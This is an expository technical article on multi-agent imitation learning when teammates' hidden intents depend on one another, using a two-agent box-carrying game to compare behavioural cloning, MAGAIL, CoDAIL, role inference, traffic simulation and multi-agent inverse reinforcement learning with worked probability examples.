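# Imitation learning when agents' intents depend on one another

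## What it means for one agent's intent to depend on another's

Imitation learning methods train a system to act like its demonstrators. The system uses recordings of people or machines doing a task to learn which actions to choose, so nobody has to define a numerical score for good behaviour beforehand. Seo and Unhelkar (2025), in *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations*, observe that conventional methods assume a single demonstrator who sees the whole situation, whereas people often do complex tasks in teams. What each team member is trying to do can depend on what the others do, want or seem to want, and the recordings usually don't include these intents or how they depend on one another.

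*Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2022) studies the problem with a small game in which Alice, a person, and Rob, a robot, must carry three boxes to a flag as fast as they can on a seven-by-seven grid. At each time step, each of them can move in one of four directions, pick up or drop a box, or do nothing. The boxes are so heavy that one moves only if both lift it and then walk the same way. Each must therefore choose a box to head for without being able to see or ask about the other's choice. If Alice heads for the box at the top left and Rob for the one at the bottom left, neither can move a box until one of them switches to the other's.

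A planner controlling both agents could work out the best joint plan in advance, and agents that followed it would never clash. Seo and Unhelkar list reasons why real teams don't coordinate this well: the members may be unable to compute a joint plan, may not have agreed on one, may make mistakes carrying it out, or may prefer different ways of doing the job. Each agent therefore has its own target.

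That hidden target is an example of an *intent*, a hidden variable that shapes an agent's choices. Alice's intent depends on Rob's, since walking to the top-left box is pointless unless he comes too. *IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024), a later paper on single demonstrators, reused the box game but made it a one-agent problem by treating the robot as part of Alice's surroundings. It left settings where "intent of each agent can be influenced by other agents" to future work, although BTIL, Seo and Unhelkar's 2022 algorithm for teams, had already let targets respond to a teammate's actions in small discrete tasks.

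### The basic terms in the box game

The *state* is everything about the task that an onlooker could observe, which here is the positions of Alice, Rob and the boxes. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. A policy that also depends on the intent $x$ is written $\pi(a \mid s, x)$. In the same state, Alice walks up if she is after the top box and down if she is after the bottom one, so a policy without $x$ has to blend the two behaviors.

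A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions, usually without any record of intents. Recording intents too takes some effort. When Seo and Unhelkar recorded people playing the game with an AI teammate, they locked the action buttons every five steps, and whenever a box moved or changed hands, until the player marked their current destination. Such interruptions are tolerable in a browser game. *Socratic* (2025), which describes an AI coach for human teams, uses a human annotator to label the intents in part of the recordings.

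The simplest way to imitate is *behavioural cloning*, which is ordinary supervised learning. We train a model to predict what Alice did in each recorded state, and do the same for Rob. The known weakness of this method is that errors compound. If the cloned Alice takes one wrong step, she lands in a state that the recordings may never have covered, where the model's next prediction is worse.

Other methods compare whole patterns of behaviour. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less:

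$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, p(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

Here $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later steps lose weight. For a single agent who sees the full state, each occupancy measure corresponds to exactly one policy, so a learner that reproduces the measure has reproduced the policy. With two agents, Alice's measure depends on Rob's policy as well as her own. For example, how often she carries a box depends on whether he comes to lift it.

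A *reward function* states numerically how much an agent values each state and action. For the box game, it could subtract one point per time step until the last box reaches the flag. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers such a function from behaviour. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) describes this as inferring another agent's hidden preferences from its behaviour, and treats it as one of several ways to imitate, since behavioural cloning and other methods need not recover any reward. A reward function has the advantage of carrying over to new circumstances. If someone moves the flag, a cloned policy may keep walking to the old spot, while a planner that has the reward function can work out the new route. However, many reward functions fit the same recordings. A function that assigns zero to everything fits any recording, because it makes every behaviour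 equally good.

A *Markov game* is a model in which several agents act at once, their joint action moves the state, and each agent has its own reward function. The box game is the special case in which the reward functions coincide. Alice's best policy depends on Rob's, and Rob's depends on Alice's. The usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. Suppose only two boxes are left, equally far away. Both agents going left is an equilibrium, because an agent who went right alone would lift nothing. Both going right is also an equilibrium. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) argue in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that single-agent inverse reinforcement learning does not carry over to groups, because there can be several equilibria and because each agent's environment changes whenever another agent changes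 its policy.

### A current subgoal or a lasting reward function

Researchers use "intent" and related terms for both subgoals and reward functions. A *subgoal* is what an agent is trying to do at the moment, such as fetching the top-left box. The reward function defines what the agent values throughout.

The vocabulary doesn't help much in telling them apart. In 2022 Seo and Unhelkar mostly wrote of "mental models" and "latent preferences", which in their experiments referred to the item a player meant to pick up or drop next. In 2025 the same two researchers called the corresponding variable a subtask, and *Socratic* calls it "intent". The "hidden preferences" in Arora and Doshi's survey, however, are reward functions.

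In the box game, Alice and Rob have the same reward function throughout, since both want all the boxes at the flag soon, but their subgoals can clash at any step. Alice's intent therefore depends on Rob's if "intent" means her subgoal, but not if it means her reward function. The same distinction applies to Arora and Doshi's main example, a car merging onto a busy motorway. The driver's preference for speed and safety lasts for the whole trip, while the aim of pulling in behind one particular car ends once the merge is over.

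A subgoal can be treated as a reward function that applies only for a short time. To produce their simulated Alice and Rob, Seo and Unhelkar gave every target its own small reward function, computed the value of each action under it, and had the agents choose higher-valued actions more often. For someone trying to infer them, subgoals and reward functions differ in whether the variable can change during a demonstration. If it stays fixed, every action in every demonstration is evidence about the same unknown, so the evidence accumulates. If it can change, an action at step 40 is only weak evidence about the target at step 5, and the learner also has to estimate the *intent dynamics*, the rule that gives the probability of an agent's next subgoal from its current one and what it observes.

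This adds considerable work even in a toy problem. The box game has 38,988 observable states and five possible targets, three for picking up and two for dropping off, giving nearly 200,000 combinations of state and target that affect each agent's next move.

### How one intent comes to depend on another

Suppose Rob is walking towards the right-hand box, Alice steps to the left, and Rob then turns round. The literature contains four accounts of what happened.

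Rob may be reacting to Alice's observed action. In Seo and Unhelkar's 2022 model, the probability of his next target depends on his current target, the state and what both agents just did, and he never works out what she wants. Alternatively, the two may be in an equilibrium, where Rob's reward function never changes but going left is his best policy given hers, and hers is best given his. Rob's goal may also refer to Alice's goal, so that he turns because he wants her to get the box she is after. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) point out in *Theory of Minds* that equilibrium analysis cannot explain agents who accept a worse result for themselves to help someone else. Finally, Rob may infer from Alice's step that she wants the left box and plan based on that belief, perhaps while allowing for what she believes about him.

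These accounts can fit the same recording but predict different behavior afterward. Suppose Rob learns that Alice pressed the wrong button. He still turns if he merely reacts to her movements, but he has no reason to turn if he acts on a belief about her target, because her step was not evidence of that target. How the influence travels also determines what can block it. In their 2025 model, Seo and Unhelkar give each member only a partial view, so a teammate working out of sight does not affect the others' choice of subgoal until they can see some sign of the work.

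### Why an observer should judge the two intents together

However it arises, dependence between intents changes what an onlooker should conclude from the same movements. A reduced version of the box game, with only a left box and a right box, shows by how much. Before anyone moves, the onlooker gives probability 0.4 to both agents wanting the left box, 0.4 to both wanting the right box, and 0.1 to each of the two cases where they want different boxes. Each agent steps towards its target with probability 0.8 and the other way with probability 0.2.

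The figure of 0.8 represents imperfect choice. Shum and colleagues model such noise by making the probability of an action proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $Q$ is the action's long-run value and $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 correspond to a value gap $\Delta Q$ with $\beta\,\Delta Q = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The correlated starting probabilities are an assumption of the example. In Seo and Unhelkar's 2022 model, the agents' starting targets are independent, and the dependence arises later, as each agent reacts to what the pair has done. A mismatch rate of 0.2 is still close to what they found in their sessions with human players, where they classed 17% of the demonstrations as suboptimal, which in this game means that Alice and Rob had different targets.

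Now Alice steps left and Rob steps right. Taken one at a time, the two are easy to judge. Alice was equally likely to want either box, and a left step is four times as likely if she wants the left one, so she wants left with probability

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.80$$

By the same reasoning Rob wants left with probability 0.20.

For each of the four combinations of intents, the joint calculation multiplies the starting probability by the probability of the two steps, then divides the result by the total of all four products, 0.196.

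| Alice wants | Rob wants | Starting probability | Probability of the steps | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.064 | 0.327 |
| right | right | 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.064 | 0.327 |
| left | right | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.064 | 0.327 |
| right | left | 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.020 |

Alice wants left in the first and third rows, which add up to 0.65. Rob wants left in the first and fourth, which add up to 0.35.

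Both estimates have moved towards the middle. The observed steps are four times as likely if Alice wants the left box and Rob wants the right as they are if both want the same box. But that disagreement was a quarter as likely to begin with as either case of agreement, so the two factors cancel exactly. This leaves three equally likely explanations: the agents want different boxes, both want the left one and Rob misstepped, or both want the right one and Alice misstepped. Alice wants the left box in two of the three, so the probability that she wants it is near two thirds. The separate calculation uses only the even odds for each agent taken alone, which amounts to a starting probability of 0.25 for every combination. It therefore gives real disagreement a probability of 0.64, about twice what the joint calculation gives.

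The effect is plainer when Rob does nothing. Let Alice step left while Rob stands still, and let standing still be equally likely whichever box he wants. His own behaviour then carries no information about his target, and an onlooker who judged him separately would stay at 0.50. Alice's step, however, raises the probability that she wants left from 0.50 to 0.80. If she does, Rob wants left with probability 0.8, which is 0.4 divided by 0.5; if she doesn't, he wants left with probability 0.2. Putting these together,

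$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

Rob has not moved, and the onlooker has learned something about him, entirely by way of Alice.

The direction of the effect depends on the task. In Seo and Unhelkar's other game, the boxes are replaced with rubbish bags that one agent can carry alone, so a good team spreads out, and agents clash when they want the same bag. If the starting probabilities are reversed to suit this game, with 0.1 for each match and 0.4 for each mismatch, Alice's step left and Rob's step right support each other. The joint calculation then makes the onlooker more confident than the separate one does, giving a probability of 0.89 that Alice wants left and 0.11 that Rob does. If Rob stands still, Alice's step left lowers the probability that he wants left from 0.50 to 0.32.

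This arithmetic is the same whether Alice leads Rob, Rob leads Alice, or both received the same instruction, so an onlooker cannot tell from the correlation alone who influences whom.

The link between intents also matters for a system that has to act in the agents' place. In the box version, Alice and Rob each step left half the time on the first move, but they step in the same direction about 61% of the time because they usually want the same box. If a system clones each of them separately with perfect accuracy and the clones choose independently, each clone still steps left half the time, but the two step in the same direction only 50% of the time.

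## Copying the group's behaviour without modelling intent

A system can copy Alice and Rob as a pair instead of one at a time, and it can then also reproduce how often they step the same way. The case for doing this and leaving their intents alone rests on a short piece of algebra. Let $\rho_\pi(s,\mathbf{a})$ be the occupancy measure of the whole group, where $\mathbf{a}$ is the joint action, the list of what every agent does at that step. Agent $i$'s expected return, its total reward with later rewards discounted, is

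$$R_i(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,\mathbf{a}}\rho_\pi(s,\mathbf{a})\,r_i(s,\mathbf{a})$$

This formula depends on the policies only through $\rho_\pi$. If the learned group has the same measure as the demonstrators, each agent gets the same return as its demonstrator for any reward function $r_i$, so it does not matter here that many reward functions fit the same recordings.

Small errors also have only a small effect on returns. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the two measures differ by $\varepsilon$ (half the sum of the absolute differences), no agent's return changes by more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the largest possible return. The argument requires rewards that depend only on states and actions, so it doesn't cover an agent that values finishing its current hidden subgoal. It also requires every member to follow the copied policy, because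 the measure doesn't show what would happen if one of them deviated.

### Cloning the agents separately or jointly

Separate cloning fits one policy for Alice, $\pi_A$, and another for Rob, $\pi_R$, by maximising $\log\pi_A(a_A\mid s)+\log\pi_R(a_R\mid s)$, summed over the recorded steps. Joint cloning fits a single policy over pairs of actions by maximising $\log\pi(a_A,a_R\mid s)$.

Suppose two boxes are equally far from the start. In half of the recordings Alice and Rob both step left, and in the other half they both step right, always from the same starting state. Each therefore steps left half the time, and cloning them separately reproduces both frequencies exactly.

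| First step | Demonstrations | Separate clones | Joint clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| both left | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| both right | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Alice left, Rob right | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Alice right, Rob left | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The separate clones step in different directions half the time, although the demonstrators never do. More recordings would not help, because each clone already matches its own demonstrator's action frequencies exactly. If each agent earns a point when the two step in the same direction, its expected reward for this step falls from 1 to 0.5. Matching each agent's frequencies separately is only guaranteed to preserve expected rewards that don't depend on what the other agents do, such as a reward for an agent's own direction.

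The errors then compound, because a mismatch leaves the two agents on opposite sides of the start, a state that appears in no recording. In a task with three such choices, the demonstrators coordinate every time, while separate clones that made each choice afresh would match on all three one time in eight.

Joint cloning avoids this, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. The box game has six actions per agent and so only 36 pairs, but the StarCraft battles in Seo and Unhelkar's 2025 experiments involve five agents with eleven actions each, or 161,051 combinations. Joint cloning also needs a way to draw one combination and tell each agent its part. A central controller can do that. Agents that act separately need a shared signal $z$, such as a coin toss that both can see or a random seed that both received beforehand, and each then follows $\pi_i(a_i\mid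 s,z)$. Two robots can easily share a seed, but a robot that has learned Rob's part and joins the real Alice shares no seed with her, so it has to rely on a convention or wait for her first step.

### Multi-agent generative adversarial imitation learning

Cloning never lets the policies practise. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced for single agents in 2016, does. It pits a policy against a *discriminator*, a classifier that tries to tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. Song and colleagues extended it to groups in 2018 as MAGAIL. The policies of all the agents together form the generator, and in the basic version each agent $i$ has its own discriminator $D_i$. After a warm start from behavioural cloning, training repeats four steps:

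1. Run the current policies together in the environment and record a batch of states and actions.
2. Draw a batch of the same size from the demonstrations.
3. Adjust each $D_i$ so that it gives higher values to agent $i$'s recorded behaviour under the current policies and lower values to the demonstrator's.
4. Adjust each agent's policy by a small reinforcement-learning step that favours behaviour with a low $D_i$. To reduce noise, this step uses a value estimate that takes the other agents' actions as input. The policy itself does not, so the agents can act apart afterwards.

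In symbols, with $\pi_E$ for the demonstrators' policies, the procedure seeks

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_i\log D_i(s,a_i)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_i\log\big(1-D_i(s,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

The optimal discriminator outputs the fraction of visits to each state-action pair that come from the learned policies rather than the real agents. If the learned Alice makes a certain move three times as often as the real one, $D_A$ is 0.75 there and the implied reward, $-\log D_A$, is 0.29. If she makes it a third as often, $D_A$ is 0.25 and the reward rises to 1.39, which encourages her to make the move more often. When the frequencies match, $D_A$ is 0.5 everywhere and the reward no longer favours any change. The policies act in the environment throughout training, so they experience the consequences of their own mistakes, but this requires access to the real environment or a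 simulator of it.

Song and colleagues give three variants for different beliefs about the rewards. If the agents share a reward, they all train on the same discriminator score. If the rewards are private and may be unrelated, each agent has its own discriminator, and the discriminators affect one another only through the environment. If two agents have opposed rewards, one trains on the discriminator's score and the other on its negative. At equilibrium in such games, the first demonstrator does at least as well against an imitator as against the second demonstrator, and an imitator that replaces the first demonstrator does no better than the original. The discriminator therefore learns to give high scores when the first demonstrator plays an imitator and low scores when an imitator plays the second demonstrator.

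The theory behind the method assumes that the inferred rewards have a single equilibrium. For one agent, preferring the most random optimal policy always gives a single answer. Song and colleagues point out that sets of Nash equilibria lack convexity, the mathematical property that guarantees this, so they have to assume a single equilibrium. The assumption fails, for example, when two boxes are at equal distance.

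MAGAIL also defines the joint policy as a product of separate policies, so it cannot represent the half-left, half-right pattern. On the first step, each discriminator receives only its own agent's action, so it cannot distinguish independent coin tosses from the demonstrations. The difference appears a step later, when the agents reach positions that are absent from the demonstrations. Suppose a discriminator could compare all four outcomes in the table directly. Adversarial training of this kind minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.693. Independent coin tosses and a pair that always goes left both have a divergence of 0.216 from the demonstrations. The pair that always goes left coordinates perfectly but loses half of the demonstrated behaviour, so an agent that prefers the right-hand box no longer gets the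 return it had in the demonstrations.

This problem did not come up in the cooperative games of the original experiments, because a fixed formula produced the demonstrations. In one game, three agents had to cover three landmarks. In the other, a "speaker" that knew the target but could not move had to guide a "listener" to it. The table gives average rewards, where closer to zero is better.

| Method | Navigation, 100 demonstrations | Navigation, 400 | Communication, 200 | Communication, 400 |
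|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | −13.50 | −13.50 | −6.22 | −6.22 |
| Behavioural cloning | −56.82 | −25.83 | −13.25 | −10.00 |
| GAIL, one agent at a time | −55.01 | −18.76 | −11.06 | −9.44 |
| MAGAIL, private rewards | −50.00 | −15.55 | −8.06 | −7.34 |
| MAGAIL, shared reward | −46.66 | −15.30 | −7.11 | −7.09 |
| Random actions | −128.13 | −128.13 | −62.49 | −62.49 |

With enough demonstrations, MAGAIL performed nearly as well as the demonstrators, and it needed fewer demonstrations than cloning did. The evidence from the competitive games is weaker. In a chase against cloned pursuers, an evader trained with private-reward MAGAIL scored −85.00 and a cloned evader scored −93.20. In a game where the agent tries to reach a target past an opponent, the corresponding scores were 28.73 and 24.22. Rewards varied widely across the 100 test episodes, so both gaps are between one and two standard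 errors and could be due to chance.

Song and colleagues also had walking robots carry a long plank over bumpy ground, using ten demonstrations from flat ground with heavier weights. Cloned teams failed 39.8% of the time and MAGAIL teams 26.2%. Only the MAGAIL teams had practised on the bumpy ground, so the difference reflects that practice as much as the imitation objective.

MAGAIL has since become a standard baseline, with mixed results. In Seo and Unhelkar's 2025 StarCraft battles, the demonstrators won 55% of the time with one army and 60% with another. MAGAIL won 27% with each, while cloning won 17% and 7%. But IQ-Learn, a single-agent method without adversarial training, won 47% with each army when Seo and Unhelkar applied it to every agent independently. In a version of the box game with limited views, MAGAIL scored −150 in every run, no better than cloning, while independent IQ-Learn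 scored −107 and the demonstrators −99. MAGAIL nearly matched the demonstrators in a flood-rescue task, where cloning scored zero. Since independent IQ-Learn often did better, much of MAGAIL's shortfall probably comes from unstable adversarial training rather than a lack of coordination.

Agents can also come close to the demonstrators' reward without closely matching their behaviour. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Agent Interactions Modeling with Correlated Policies*, compared MAGAIL with their own method, CoDAIL, in the same family of games. In the speaker-and-listener game, the two methods came almost equally close to the demonstrators' reward, with gaps of 0.64 and 0.63. But the divergence between where the agents and the demonstrators spent their time was 34.7 for MAGAIL and 6.4 for CoDAIL. Zero would be a perfect match, and random agents scored 217. This divergence is the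 more relevant measure for someone who wants to reproduce the group's behaviour for its own sake, for instance in a simulation.

### Restoring coordination with roles and correlated policies

One way to supply the missing signal is to infer it from the recordings, as *Coordinated Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Le, Yue and colleagues, 2017) does for the defence of professional soccer teams. The recordings did not label players' positions, and slot 3 may hold a left back in one recording and a striker in another. A policy trained on "player 3" would therefore blend two jobs. Players can also swap positions during play.

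Le and colleagues treat each player's role as a hidden variable and learn it together with the policies. They use a hidden Markov model, which gives the probability of the next role given the current one and of a player's movements given the role. The model scores how well every player fits every role, and a matching algorithm then assigns each role to one player to maximise the total fit. With the roles fixed, the method trains one policy per role, runs the policies together, updates the role model from the result, and starts again. During these runs, each policy receives the other policies' predicted positions instead of the recorded ones, so it learns to cope with small errors in its teammates' positions. The runs lengthen from one step to ten during training.

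The effect is easiest to measure in Le and colleagues' smaller test, where four predators must surround a prey on a grid and each demonstrator always takes the same side. With inferred roles, the imitators failed in 8% of games and took 22 steps on average when they succeeded. With arbitrary roles, they failed in 70% and took 42 steps, even though the researchers had slowed the prey down for them. The demonstrators failed in 2% and took 18.3 steps.

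The soccer data covered 45 games and contained 7,500 sets of player trajectories, or about 1.3 million frames. Learned roles again substantially reduced the average distance between imitated and real players. The choice between one central policy for all the defenders and a separate policy for each made little difference by comparison, so once roles are assigned, players can be controlled separately with little loss of accuracy.

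Roles determine which agent does which job. They would solve a case in which Alice goes left and Rob goes right in half of the recordings and they swap in the other half, because "the one who goes left" is a consistent role. They do not solve the case in the table, where both agents must make the same choice and that choice varies. A role is also a simple kind of intent, so a method that uses roles is already modelling intent.

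CoDAIL takes another route, the *correlated policy*. Instead of multiplying two separate policies, Liu and colleagues write the joint policy as

$$\pi(a_i,a_{-i}\mid s)=\pi_i(a_i\mid s,a_{-i})\;\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except agent $i$. Agent $i$ thus chooses in light of what the others do. Since all of them move at once, it cannot observe those actions, so each agent learns a model of the others by supervised learning, draws a guess from it, and responds to the guess. The discriminators take in everyone's actions too.

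In the two-box example, CoDAIL's models of the other agents do not coordinate Alice and Rob. Alice's model predicts that Rob goes left half the time. She draws "left" from it and goes left. Rob draws independently, so the pair still mismatches on half of its first steps. CoDAIL's measured gains are nevertheless large. In the game of reaching a target past an opponent, its divergence from the demonstrators was 3.1, against 51.7 for MAGAIL. A version that kept separate policies but gave the discriminators everyone's actions reached only 46.6, so most of the gain came from modelling the other agents, presumably because this improves how each policy learns to react to the situation. These divergences come from a single random seed, and Liu and colleagues had also trained their demonstrators with models of one another, which suits CoDAIL.

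The formula does hold literally when one agent moves first and the other watches. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, and *Imitation Learning of Correlated Policies in Stackelberg Games* (2025) applies correlated policies to that setting.

### Traffic simulation

The largest current use of joint imitation is simulating road users, so that engineers can test self-driving cars without driving them on real roads. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark from the self-driving company, gives a simulator a map and one second of a real traffic scene. It must then produce 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The training set has about 487,000 scenes.

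Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, built on SMART, a model that represents movement as a vocabulary of short motions and predicts each road user's next motion as a language model predicts the next word. The version they trained has only seven million parameters, and its training uses no individual driver's reward function. Within a time step, it selects each road user's motion separately, as separate cloning does, but each selection depends on what all of them have done so far. Two cars that meet at a narrow gap may both start forward, but each can respond to the other's move at the next step. Frequent observation therefore replaces a shared signal, as long as the first mismatch doesn't cause a crash.

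Pei and colleagues' final system, SMART-R1, scored 0.7858 for realism and ranked first on the 2025 leaderboard when they submitted it. The rule-based simulator SUMO scored 0.653 on the 2024 edition, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). The editions differ, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

The score measures how probable the real outcome is under the simulated futures. If a car's simulated speed falls in the same band as its real speed in 8 of the 32 futures, that moment scores 0.25. The benchmark averages these scores over moments and road users, then over features such as acceleration, distance to others and distance to the road edge. Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because real drivers in the same situation do different things.

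SMART-R1 also uses more than imitation. Pei and colleagues first trained the model by cloning. They then let it run freely and trained it to choose, among its likeliest motions, those that stayed closest to the recording. Next they used reinforcement learning with the realism score itself as the reward, then repeated the second stage. They added the later stages because a cloned model's errors compound and because cloning does not directly penalise collisions. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, likewise start from SMART and fine-tune it on a version of the realism score. They argue that training only on recorded situations misses the way drivers react to one another. Neither system models the drivers' intents, but both replace the missing reward with a designed one, and SMART-R1's leaderboard score partly reflects training on the test measure.

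Scores averaged over individual road users can miss the half-mismatch problem. If each of the two cars at the gap yields half the time, each car's speeds look right individually, and only the distance between the cars shows that both sometimes go at once. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) calls for measures of the whole scene, such as how often any two simulated vehicles collide. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) reports the Waymo score alongside collisions, road departures and traffic violations among all moving road users, because the Waymo benchmark scores only a selected group.

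## Fixed private goals that meet in an equilibrium

A traffic simulator that copies how drivers behave at a narrow gap learns only about that gap. An engineer who knew how much each driver cares about arriving soon and avoiding a crash could also work out what they would do if the city widened the road.

The main reason to explain a group's behaviour by fixed private goals is that they can account for apparent changes of intent, even in situations nobody recorded. On this view, an agent's intent is a lasting reward function, and an apparent change of intent is the agent's best response to what the others are doing. When Alice steps left and Rob turns round, his reward function stays the same, but her step has changed the best way to get the boxes to the flag. A model in which his target shifts needs a rule for how likely he is to switch after each kind of step, whereas the fixed-goal model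 derives the switch from his reward function. If someone swaps the boxes for ones that Rob can carry alone, he no longer has a reason to turn round, but a rule copied from the old recordings would still predict that he does.

The view also allows for agents who want different things. Two drivers who each want to go first share no goal, but one brakes because that is her best response to the other car, which is already moving.

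### Inverse reinforcement learning in a Markov game

In a Markov game, inverse reinforcement learning looks for one reward function per agent, $r_1,\dots,r_n$, under which the demonstrated policies form an equilibrium:

$$R_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\ \ge\ R_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})\qquad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every other policy } \pi_i'$$

$R_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return under $r_i$, and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' policies. These policies are fixed in each inequality, so Rob is treated as part of Alice's environment, and testing a candidate reward function for her is no harder than in the single-agent case.

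Most methods guess the rewards, compute how agents with those rewards would act, compare the result with the recordings and adjust the guess. When there are several equilibria, the rewards alone don't determine how the agents would act. Suppose that the left box is five steps away and the right one eight, and that Alice and Rob always go right out of habit. Both going right is an equilibrium, since neither can lift the left box alone. A learner that guesses the correct reward function, "boxes at the flag, soon", may still compute the equilibrium in which both go left, find that it doesn't match the recordings and reject the correct guess. A single agent may also have several optimal policies, but they all earn the same return, whereas these two equilibria earn different returns.

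### Noisy best response

An exact equilibrium is also a poor fit for real recordings. If Rob goes right once in fifty tries, he cannot strictly prefer left, and the only reward functions that pass the test make him indifferent between the two. A *noisy best response* allows for mistakes and makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. It uses the exponential formula from the box game, with an average over what the others might do:

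$$\pi_i(a_i\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}[Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})]\big)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}[Q_i(s,a_i',a_{-i})]\big)}$$

$Q_i$ now gives the value of a joint action, and $\beta$ is the reliability of choice, as before. The formula averages over the other agents' actions because agent $i$ knows how they tend to act but not what they are about to do. If every agent's policy satisfies the formula at once, the group is in a noisy equilibrium, which economists call a quantal response equilibrium.

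With two actions, the formula reduces to a simple rule: the logarithm of the odds of choosing left equals $\beta$ times the difference in expected payoff between left and right. This makes it possible to work backwards from choices to values. Suppose Alice goes left with probability 0.9 and Rob with probability 0.8, and each values only going the same way as the other. Set $\beta$ to 1, and let $v_A$ and $v_R$ be what a match is worth to each. If Rob goes left, he matches Alice with probability 0.9; if he goes right, with probability 0.1. The difference in his expected payoff is $0.8\,v_R$. For Alice, who faces a less predictable partner, it is $0.6\,v_A$. Therefore

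$$v_R=\frac{\ln(0.8/0.2)}{0.8}=\frac{1.386}{0.8}\approx 1.73,\qquad v_A=\frac{\ln(0.9/0.1)}{0.6}=\frac{2.197}{0.6}\approx 3.66$$

Alice is only a little more consistent than Rob, but matching is worth more than twice as much to her. She goes left more often than he does, even though she has less reason to because her partner is less likely to be there.

These values predict behaviour that the recordings don't contain. If Alice's new partner is a machine that goes left 60% of the time whatever she does, her payoff difference falls to $3.66\times0.2\approx0.73$, so she should go left about 68% of the time. A behavioural clone of Alice would still go left 90% of the time.

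Even with noise, the game can have multiple equilibria, so the values inferred uniquely from behaviour do not determine that behaviour. With the same two values, the formula also holds if Alice goes left with probability 0.1 and Rob with probability 0.2, or if each goes left with probability 0.5. This game has three equilibria whenever $v_A v_R$ is greater than 4, and here the product is about 6.3.

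The problem is worse when the recordings mix different kinds of pairs. Suppose half come from pairs who favour left and half from pairs who favour right equally strongly. In the pooled data, each agent goes left half the time. If a partner is equally likely to go left or right, both choices have the same expected payoff no matter how much a match is worth, so the pooled data fit any value of matching.

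The inversion also requires assuming a value for $\beta$, because the choices reveal only the product of $\beta$ and the payoff. A careful agent with weak preferences makes the same choices as a careless one with strong preferences. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates the noise level and the rewards together, after fixing the overall size of the reward. The inversion further assumes that each agent values only matching, since a liking for the left side worth 1.39 would explain Rob's choices equally well. Some recent methods accept such ambiguity. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) describes an algorithm that recovers a set of feasible reward functions, and *MA-UITD* (2026) claims only to find rewards compatible with the recordings.

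### Multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The arithmetic works for one choice between two boxes, but in a game with many steps and states, nobody can list the payoffs, so a learner has to estimate them from recordings. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) introduced MA-AIRL for this. It keeps MAGAIL's contest between policies and discriminators but designs the discriminator so that a reward function can be extracted from it.

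Their first step is to choose an equilibrium that is always unique. Imagine that Alice and Rob reconsider before they act. Alice picks an action by the exponential formula, given the action that Rob currently has in mind. Rob then does the same given hers, and they go round many times:

$$\pi_i(a_i\mid s,a_{-i})\ \propto\ \exp\big(\beta\,Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big)$$

Each agent now responds to the others' actual actions instead of an average over them. Every combination of actions has a nonzero probability, so the process settles into a single long-run distribution over joint actions, called the *logistic stochastic best response equilibrium*. In a game with several steps, the construction starts from the last step and works backwards.

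The change matters for the mixed recordings. Suppose Alice and Rob go the same way in 90% of the recordings, half of the time left and half of the time right. We could learn nothing from this with the averaged formula. But when Rob goes left, Alice goes left nine times out of ten, so a match is worth $\ln 9\approx2.20$ to her, and likewise to him. Conversely, a shared value of 2.20 gives a single distribution: both go left 45% of the time, both go right 45%, and each mismatch occurs 5% of the time. This model is unrealistic for two agents who move at once and can't see each other's choice, and it fits best where the agents have some convention or signal that an observer doesn't see.

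The second step is to make the fitting manageable. Ideally one would choose the reward parameters $\omega$ that make the recorded joint actions most probable. But the long-run distribution generally has no formula that a computer could maximise, so Yu and colleagues use a *pseudolikelihood*, which multiplies each agent's probability given what the others did:

$$\max_\omega\ \sum_{\text{recordings}}\ \sum_t\sum_i\log\pi_i\big(a_i^t\mid a_{-i}^t,s^t;\omega_i\big)$$

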